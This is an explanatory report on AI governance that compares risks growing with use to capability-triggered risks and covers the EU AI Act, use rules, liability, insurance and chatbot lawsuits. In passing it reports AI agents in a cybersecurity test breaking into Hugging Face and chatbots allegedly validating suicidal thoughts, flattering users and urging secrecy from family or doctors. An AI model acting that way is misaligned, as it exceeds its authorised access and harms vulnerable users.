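# AI governance instruments for risks that grow with use and risks triggered by capability

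## How do risks that grow with use differ from risks triggered by a capability?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and public bodies that societies use to try to limit the harm from artificial intelligence while keeping its benefits. Much of the current debate concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which people use in thousands of ways that developers did not choose in advance. Companies that train the most capable of these models are known as frontier developers, though each law sets its own thresholds for who qualifies.

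An adoption-scaled risk is one whose expected harm rises roughly in proportion to how widely people use a system. For example, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice once in ten thousand conversations does little damage with a thousand users and a great deal with a billion. A capability-triggered risk is negligible until some system can perform a particular dangerous task, and serious from then on even if few people use that system. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen poses this second kind of risk.

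The difference matters for policy because a rule can greatly reduce one kind of risk but barely affect the other. For example, a health regulator might make chatbot advice safer for every patient in a country without limiting what one person can do alone with a downloaded model.

### Harm in proportion to use

For adoption-scaled risk a simple product will do:

expected harm = users × rate of harm × severity

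OpenAI has published a number that roughly fits the middle of this formula. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as cited in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). That is about 1.2 million people a week.

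The user count has since grown by half, while the published rate has not changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new rate, and in August NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 2025 estimate to calculate a figure of over 1.35 million people. By December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If the rate were still 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million people a week.

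These are counts of people who show signs of distress, not of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, and the conversation may have helped some of them. OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false positives and that, because these events are so rare, a small change in method can change the estimate a lot. Estimating harm from the 1.2 million figure would require knowing how often the model responds badly in these conversations and how often a bad response changes what the person then does. OpenAI's tests give only a rough idea of how often the model responds badly. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's own standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% should not be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose the test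 conversations for their difficulty.

The last term, severity, can be as high as death. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations, but notes that such links do not establish the cause.

Even with these gaps, the formula shows how the terms trade off. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update cut the rate of inadequate responses on self-harm in real traffic by 65%. If everything else stayed the same, a 50% rise in users would still leave about half as many inadequate responses as before (1.5 × 0.35 = 0.53). So wider use need not increase harm if the rate falls fast enough. However, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use the product more often and for a broader range of tasks over time, so exposure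 can grow faster than the number of accounts.

Large numbers make this sort of risk fairly easy to observe. If the 1.2 million cases were independent of one another, chance alone would typically shift the weekly total by about 1,100 (the square root of 1.2 million), or less than a tenth of one percent, so a real change in the rate would stand out. Regulators can follow the trend, insurers can price the risk, and developers can compare successive models and fix problems before most of the harm has happened.

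### When one event is enough

Capability-triggered risk calls for a different calculation, because the worry is a single catastrophe and not a running total. Suppose that k actors have access to a dangerous capability, and that each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each actor then fails to cause one with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

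chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Until the capability exists, p is close to zero, and so is the result, whatever the value of k. A billion users of a model that cannot help with a pathogen add nothing to the risk of an engineered pandemic. Once the capability exists, even a small p matters. The table uses a p of 0.1% a year, which is an illustrative value and not an estimate for any real weapon.

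| Actors with access (k) | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 10 | 1.0% | 69 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8 months |

For small numbers of actors the chance is close to k × p, so this risk also grows proportionally, but with the number of dangerous actors who have access. That number has very little to do with ordinary adoption. A thousand such actors would be fewer than one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users. They would not show up in any survey of how businesses use AI, and AI use across the economy could double without adding another dangerous actor.

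The formula treats actors as alike and independent, and reality could differ a good deal on both points. Almost no one wants to cause a catastrophe, so a handful of people with intent and skill may account for almost all of the risk. If one group publishes a working method, p rises for all the others, and a good defence lowers p for everyone. Actors include not only outsiders but also the developer's own staff and any AI system that pursues a harmful goal no one asked it to pursue.

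*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why adoption is slow and where that explanation stops applying. It separates the invention of new AI methods from the building of products and from adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan use "diffusion" for the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and they expect it to take decades, as it did with electricity. One study they cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Caution slows adoption further in high-stakes settings. A sepsis prediction tool that had seemed accurate in its developer's own validation missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

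In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. A hospital has to validate a tool, train its staff and answer for mistakes, whereas someone planning a cyberattack needs access to a model and can tolerate many failed attempts before one succeeds. They therefore base their argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance, or whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

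Someone with access may still fail, because a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that people rarely write down, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out. A model that removes the information barrier leaves those obstacles in place, so p may rise in steps as AI systems help with one obstacle after another. "Triggered" is therefore a simplification that fits attacks carried out entirely in software better than those that require someone to grow, build or transport something.

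### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a similar-sounding but different distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, typically brought about by a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with human survival. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, institutions and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse.

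Kasirzadeh finds three differences between decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe starts from one system, spreads through nearly every part of society and accelerates in one direction. An accumulative one starts from many systems, spreads through particular clusters of institutions and builds up as the disruptions interact. She thinks governments need both centralised control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear nonproliferation, and, for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find.

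Both of her types of risk are existential, and she distinguishes them by how the disaster unfolds. Adoption-scaled and capability-triggered risks can be of any size, and they differ in what makes them grow. The two schemes overlap in places, since a hostile superintelligence would be both decisive and capability-triggered. But an engineered outbreak that killed fifty thousand people would be capability-triggered without threatening humanity's survival. A chatbot that gave ten million people the wrong answer about their taxes would be an adoption-scaled problem, but probably not a step towards collapse.

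Kasirzadeh's argument also exposes a weakness in the formula for adoption-scaled risk. Multiplying users by rate and severity assumes that harms simply add up, so that the millionth injury harms society as much as the first. Accumulative risk arises when this assumption fails because each disruption leaves institutions less able to absorb the next. Kasirzadeh supports the idea with a thought experiment about the year 2040 and calls for simulations to test it. The thought experiment shows how harms could compound but provides little evidence of how likely this is. Still, the possibility is reason enough not to trust the formula at very high levels of use.

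The same thought experiment combines the two kinds of risk. In her scenario, by 2040 AI assistants and connected devices are used throughout homes, markets and public services, and years of AI-made disinformation have worn down public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash, failures spread to hospitals and communications, and distrust hinders recovery. The attack depends on a capability that only a few have, but the damage depends on how much everyone else relies on AI. One could write the expected loss as the chance of an attack, 1 − (1 − p)^k, times a severity that rises with adoption. Limiting access would lower the chance of an attack, and requiring hospitals to be able to run without their AI systems would lower the severity.

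### The path from training to harm

An AI model goes through training, testing, release and use, and in some cases it then causes injury. Governance instruments apply at different points in this sequence. Capability-side instruments apply to what a model can do or to the resources used to build it, while use-side instruments apply where people use AI or where the harm occurs.

At the training stage, the main instrument is the compute threshold, which places duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, so a threshold can apply before the model exists. Export controls on advanced chips apply even earlier and are a form of nonproliferation, which means limiting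 how many actors can obtain a powerful AI capability. They are meant to keep k in the formula small.

Testing comes next, during and after training. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. In effect, it checks for signs that p has moved away from zero.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before public release, or without any release at all. Only a few thousand employees may be using the model at this stage, so harm that grows with adoption is small. But the model already has all its capabilities, and a rule that takes effect only at release comes too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company before then.

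Governments can also intervene at the point of release, by requiring a licence or by blocking a particular model that they consider too dangerous. The developer's control after release depends on how it releases the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access can refuse requests, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot recall it, and anyone with a copy can use later discoveries about what it can do. For this reason Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments could truly enforce nonproliferation only by restricting open-weight models, and even paid access to capable closed ones. The policy researcher Helen Toner's term "adaptation buffer" concerns how long k stays small after a capability first appears at the frontier.

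Once a model is in use, rules on particular uses apply. For example, a medical regulator may require evidence before a hospital relies on an AI diagnosis, or a financial regulator may require automatic halts in trading. Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about a product's harms after its release. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority when something goes wrong. For capability-triggered risks, the most valuable reports concern precursor events, which are smaller incidents or near misses that share a cause with a possible catastrophe.

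Liability applies after an injury, when a court can order a developer or user of AI to pay for it, and insurance spreads that cost in return for a premium. Both are also meant to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for it has a reason to train and test more carefully. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Examples include better software patching and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in such measures before heavily restricting models.

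## What can rules on particular uses of AI reach?

Use-based rules place duties on whoever supplies or runs an AI system for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or diagnosing patients. The same model may therefore face strict rules in a hospital and almost none in a video game. This approach suits many risks that grow with use, because the harm from a mistake depends on what the system is used for. A system that misjudges 2% of cases does far more harm deciding who gets a loan than recommending films.

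### The EU's high-risk regime

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most ambitious law of this kind. Most of its duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Suppose a company sells an employer software that ranks job applicants. The software has learned from past hiring decisions and ranks women below equally qualified men.

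The provider first has to work out whether its software counts as high-risk. This depends on the software's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines as the use that the provider describes in its own documentation. The classification rule (European Commission, *Article 6*) covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is products such as medical devices, and their safety components, where EU product law already requires an outside check. The second is sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so the ranking software qualifies as high-risk.

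A provider may claim that a system on the list is exempt from the label if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document the claim and register the system. Systems that profile people, such as software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics, do not qualify for an exception.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling whole domains "high-risk", because the tasks within a domain vary so much. In recruitment, one tool might schedule interviews while another decides whom to reject. The exceptions answer part of this objection, since the scheduling tool could probably claim one. But providers can use them only to take harmless tasks out of the high-risk category. A dangerous task in an unlisted domain stays outside it unless lawmakers extend the list. Others think the exceptions are already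 too generous. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's finding that industry lobbying produced broad carve-outs.

Before selling the software, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. One requirement is a risk management process that considers both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking found on other regulated products and registers the system (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). The maker of a hiring tool does all this itself. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently fall within the remit of outside assessors (European Union, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*).

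The provider also has no official figure to meet. Levy and Perl point out that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in numbers, whereas aviation rules allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. On their account, a provider could complete the assessment even though no authority has decided what gap between men's and women's rankings is too large.

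The employer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and make sure that any input data it controls are representative, according to Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. If it uses a high-risk system on its own staff, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. These duties create several chances to detect the bias, though human oversight may be the weakest of them, because a recruiter who reviews one ranking at a time could easily miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of applicants.

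None of this applies to the hiring tool yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new dates will hold even if the standards are late again.

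Some systems may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy in time can go on selling new copies of the same design. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a hiring system that could stay outside the Act indefinitely if its vendor launches it before December 2027. Vendors update such software often, so the exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk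 systems are too demanding, and that the EU has delayed them without fixing this.

### Do rules on uses change outcomes?

Europe's high-risk duties are still a year away, so the evidence has to come from narrower rules elsewhere. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against discrimination at work, whether a manager or software makes the decision. In 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors. According to the EEOC, the company's application software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified people. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, which is less than $2,000 for each of them.

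The EEOC did not need a special AI law to bring this case. But the discrimination was discovered only because one applicant submitted the same application twice with different birth dates and got an interview when she appeared younger. The software used a simple age limit, but a model that had learned to mark people down from subtler clues would be much harder to catch this way.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law meant to expose hiring bias even when no applicant suspects it. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human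 judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one the law doesn't cover. The number of published audits also doesn't show whether employers hire more fairly.

OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a mental health product, so the millions of conversations in which users show signs of suicidal thinking would not make it high-risk under Annex III. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, avoids this problem by defining a companion chatbot by how it can behave. The law covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for customer service bots and some other systems. On a natural reading, this includes some general assistants that their developers never described as companions.

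Under the law, operators must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the operator must make clear that they are not. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

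That number will be hard to interpret, because referrals could rise if more users were in distress or if the chatbot became better at recognising distress. To find out whether the law prevents harm, researchers would need to know what happened to people after referral. OpenAI's large reported improvement in responses about self-harm came in 2025, before the law took effect, so public pressure and lawsuits may explain it just as well as the prospect of regulation.

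### Where the weapon case drops out

A general-purpose model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify as high-risk under the EU rules applied above to the hiring tool. It clearly meets the first criterion on the Commission's checklist, being an AI system, but its intended purpose does not make it high-risk. The developer's documentation describes an assistant for writing, research and programming, and probably forbids any use for weapons. That purpose matches nothing in Annex III, and the model is not part of a regulated product. The high-risk rules therefore don't require the developer to complete a conformity assessment or plan for foreseeable misuse, because those duties apply only to systems that already qualify as high-risk.

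The novice's plans do not bring the model under the Act's high-risk rules, because making weapons is not one of the listed uses. Someone who turns a general-purpose system to a listed use can take on the duties of a provider, as might an employer that adapted a general chatbot to rank applicants. The novice does not have a deployer's duties either, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the definition quoted by Taylor Wessing both confirm. Removing the exemption would achieve little, because someone planning a mass killing will not comply with duties such as appointing a competent person to oversee the system.

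Adding more uses to the list would not solve the problem either. If the EU added "helping to make weapons" to Annex III of the AI Act, the duties would bind only providers who declared that purpose, and no provider would declare it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which depend partly on how much compute was used to train the model.

One rule in the Omnibus itself works differently. From 2 December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The EU suggests training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and monitoring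 for abuse. A company that sells a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban simply by leaving nude images out of its product description.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule about help with weapons. It would apply to what a model can do, whatever its declared purpose, so it would be a capability-side instrument. It would be harder to enforce than the ban on intimate images. An inspector can test an image generator in minutes, and victims often come forward. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen takes specialists and careful experiments, and the first real failure could be a catastrophe. The reference to significant technical modification might also leave a gap for open-weight models whose safeguards can be removed only by retraining.

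### The argument for regulating use and not models

People who want governments to regulate the use of AI models rather than the models themselves point out that a model's effects depend on how people use it. A developer cannot foresee every use, and restricting the model burdens harmless users as well as dangerous ones. Fraud and murder are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses.

The policy writer Dean Ball made a version of this argument in May 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He separated rules on AI uses from rules on conduct. Under a conduct rule, discrimination is illegal whoever or whatever carries it out, and lawmakers do not need to draw up a list of AI applications. His example of a bad use rule was the EU's ban on AI that infers emotions at work or in schools. OpenAI had just shown a ChatGPT model guessing a researcher's mood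 through a phone camera. A teacher may lawfully read a pupil's face, Ball reasoned, so he saw no obvious reason to forbid a chatbot from doing so. (One reason might be scale, since a teacher cannot watch every face in a school all day.)

Ball was partly replying to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that use-based rules often reach much further than rules aimed at the technology. Hammond has a point about the number of people affected. Annex III could impose duties on thousands of employers, banks and schools, whereas only a few companies train frontier models.

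The hiring case mostly supports Ball. The EEOC acted against iTutorGroup under an ordinary conduct rule, and the employer was a known company that a court could order to pay. Conduct rules alone are weaker when applicants cannot tell that software treated them unfairly. That is the best reason for adding duties to test, keep records and inform people.

By 2025 Ball himself considered rules on use insufficient. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he still wanted the authorities to punish illegal uses after the fact, but he complained that many use-based laws add paperwork in advance without settling what responsible use looks like. He preferred that regulators set measurable standards for the industries they oversee. He also thought punishment after the fact could prove inadequate. If AI agents committed 10,000 successful frauds in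 a day, the police would have to pursue each case, while the model's developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next one. In his view, only the developer can take primary responsibility for some precautions, such as making a model harder to trick or watching for illicit requests.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the weapon. A rule on use could still help if the novice needs something from a law-abiding supplier. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen orders without the customer's cooperation. Without such a supplier, the rule depends on deterring the novice directly.

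In the earlier illustration, 1,000 people with access to the capability produced a 63% chance of a catastrophe within a year. If the threat of prison deterred nine out of ten of them, the chance would fall to 9.5%, assuming the remaining hundred were typical of the group. The drop would probably be smaller, because the people least afraid of prison are also likely to be the most determined. By contrast, if nine out of ten employers obeyed a rule against biased hiring tools, most of the harm would disappear, and a court could still order the tenth to compensate the people it had rejected.

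## Can liability and insurance make developers prevent both kinds of harm?

A developer that expects to be liable for the harm its model causes will take more care, but only up to the point where extra care costs more than it saves.

Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice does $10 million of harm a year. A filter costing $2 million would prevent $6 million of it, and a panel of doctors costing $3 million would prevent another $1 million. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will buy the filter but won't hire the doctors. If the dollar figures measure the harm accurately, this is also the cheapest outcome for society, and it doesn't require a regulator to know that the filter exists.

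How much the developer pays depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so a developer with the filter would probably owe nothing for the remaining $4 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would owe the $4 million no matter how careful it had been. American law already applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities. Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

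The developer buys the filter under either rule. But if the number of users doubles, the remaining harm doubles to $8 million, and only strict liability makes the developer count the extra $4 million as a cost of growth. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980. His argument implies that, for risks that grow with use, negligence mainly reduces the rate of harm, while strict liability also gives developers a reason to limit risky use.

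Product liability law in the United States falls between strict liability and negligence. Someone who sues over a defective design need not prove that the company was careless, but courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible.

### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, the company's app for talking to fictional characters. Her lawyers describe the suit as the first wrongful-death case against an American AI company.

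The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage. She also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

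Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). According to the family's law firm, Edelson (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and, in a court filing quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT.

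Many more families have since sued. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with eleven others so that one judge could manage them together. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

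The companies and families still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside product liability law and leave the families to prove negligence. The families reply that OpenAI made design decisions, such as encouraging emotional intimacy, that a court can judge as it would judge the design of a car.

A recent case shows how a lawsuit can draw attention to an easy precaution. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT had given her a 25-day schedule for stopping it and told her to hide the plan from her doctor. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models let no user override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but gave the guidance on medical advice less weight, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit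 After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They argue that if OpenAI could build a firm limit for copyright, it could have built one for prescriptions. These allegations are unproven, but more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so a ruling for the family could affect many users.

Both companies changed their products after families sued. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it added parental controls a month later. In February 2026, it withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the cases, from its consumer app.

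The timing suggests that liability had some effect, but doesn't show how much. In the same period, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating companion chatbots, California was passing a law on them, and the deaths had brought bad publicity. These pressures also reinforce one another, since a rule on use can give courts a standard of care to apply. The parents of a 13-year-old who allegedly planned her suicide with Google's Gemini are suing partly under California's new law, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*.

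State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, chiefly accusing it of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The suits cite a July incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Iowa's suit includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. This count is unusual because it concerns what a developer does with a capable system during testing, when the system may have no customers.

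### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

The same mechanism breaks down when the harm is larger than the developer's assets. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected liability is:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The developer therefore has a financial reason to count only a tenth of the risk. A safety measure that cost $300 million and halved the chance of the catastrophe would spare society $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because courts cannot collect money that a bankrupt company doesn't have. If a catastrophe ended civilisation, there would be no court to award damages.

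A second difficulty is proving that a particular model contributed to the harm. The chatbot cases rest on long conversation records, and the people who died had talked to one identifiable product. After an engineered outbreak, investigators might never find the culprit. If they did, the culprit might have used several models as well as textbooks, and an open-weight model running on a private computer might leave no record with its developer. The victims' lawyers would then have to show that the attack would have failed without one particular model.

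Developers also have a defence when an attacker acts deliberately, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a crime that someone else chose to commit, unless the company should have foreseen it. The suits over two mass shootings are testing how far this defence protects AI developers. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that after the victims' families and survivors amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in late November 2026 to dismiss those too.

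The suits over a mass shooting in Canada present a harder case for OpenAI. According to Edelson, which also represents these families, the company has acknowledged that it did not alert the police to the shooter's conversations, and Altman has publicly apologised. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have psychotherapists' duty to report a patient's credible threats. If the families win, developers will have a stronger reason to watch for dangerous users, including those who ask about pathogens. But such a duty would cover only models that run on a developer's own servers.

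Even a strong claim takes years. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and at the start of December 2026 the parties were still arguing about which body of law applied. For harm that grows with use, the delay is harmful but tolerable, since a ruling can still protect later users. After a catastrophe there may be little left to protect, so liability has to work almost entirely through developers' expectation, beforehand, that they would be held liable.

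### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that victims could not collect compensation after a true catastrophe. Weil would therefore make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish outrageous conduct rather than to charge for the risk of a worse harm.

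The $1 trillion example shows how this could work. The developer already expects to pay $100 million, which leaves $900 million of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the same weakness in the model has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident first, for example by helping someone make a toxin that injures a dozen people. A court could set punitive damages in that case at:

$900 million ÷ 0.05 = $18 billion

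A 5% chance of paying $18 billion adds the missing $900 million to the developer's expected costs. The developer now has reason to buy the $300 million safety measure, if the measure also halves the chance of the smaller accident.

On these numbers, the developer could pay the award only if the smaller accident were at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. With a 0.5% chance of a smaller accident, the award would have to be $180 billion, which is again more than the developer has. The award would also never be triggered if the model gave no earlier sign of danger.

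Weil would add two measures. One is strict liability, because negligence requires the plaintiff to prove a specific lack of care. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, names this burden of proof as one of two main gaps in current law. The gap is especially wide if no one yet knows how to make a system safe, since a developer can take every known precaution and still expose the public to a large risk. The other is compulsory insurance, with requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines. An insurer that stood to lose billions would want to examine the model before covering it. If no insurer would accept the risk, the developer could not lawfully go ahead, so insurance would work rather like a licence that private companies issue.

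To set the award, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred, and the award would rise or fall by the same factor. The award could also be too large to be constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the toxin victims received $50 million, an $18 billion award would be 360 times as much. State legislatures cannot override that limit. Some states, including California, also forbid companies from insuring against punitive damages, which would interfere with Weil's insurance requirement.

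The most serious objection is that developers might avoid the award by eliminating the small accidents while leaving the large risk as it was. For example, a developer could block every question about the toxin without making its model any less useful for building a pathogen. This would be worse than doing nothing if the accident would have alerted everyone else. Weil concedes the danger and proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This removes the reward for cosmetic fixes, but courts could then award no punitive damages for a catastrophic risk whose causes differ from those of any smaller accident.

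Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments pass proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the underlying problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. His view is persuasive for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, since the developer usually knows more than a regulator about where its product fails. For the largest harms, though, his plan needs new legislation, willing insurers and a change in how courts treat punitive damages. Legislators who could deliver all this could probably also require safety tests by law.

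### Nuclear liability as a model

The United States already has a liability system for nuclear power, an industry whose worst accident could bankrupt any company in it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private firms were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. Each plant's operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest.

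For a serious enough release of radiation, operators must also give up many of their usual legal defences. Victims then do not have to prove carelessness, which makes it much easier to claim compensation. But $16 billion is small compared with what a major accident can cost. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

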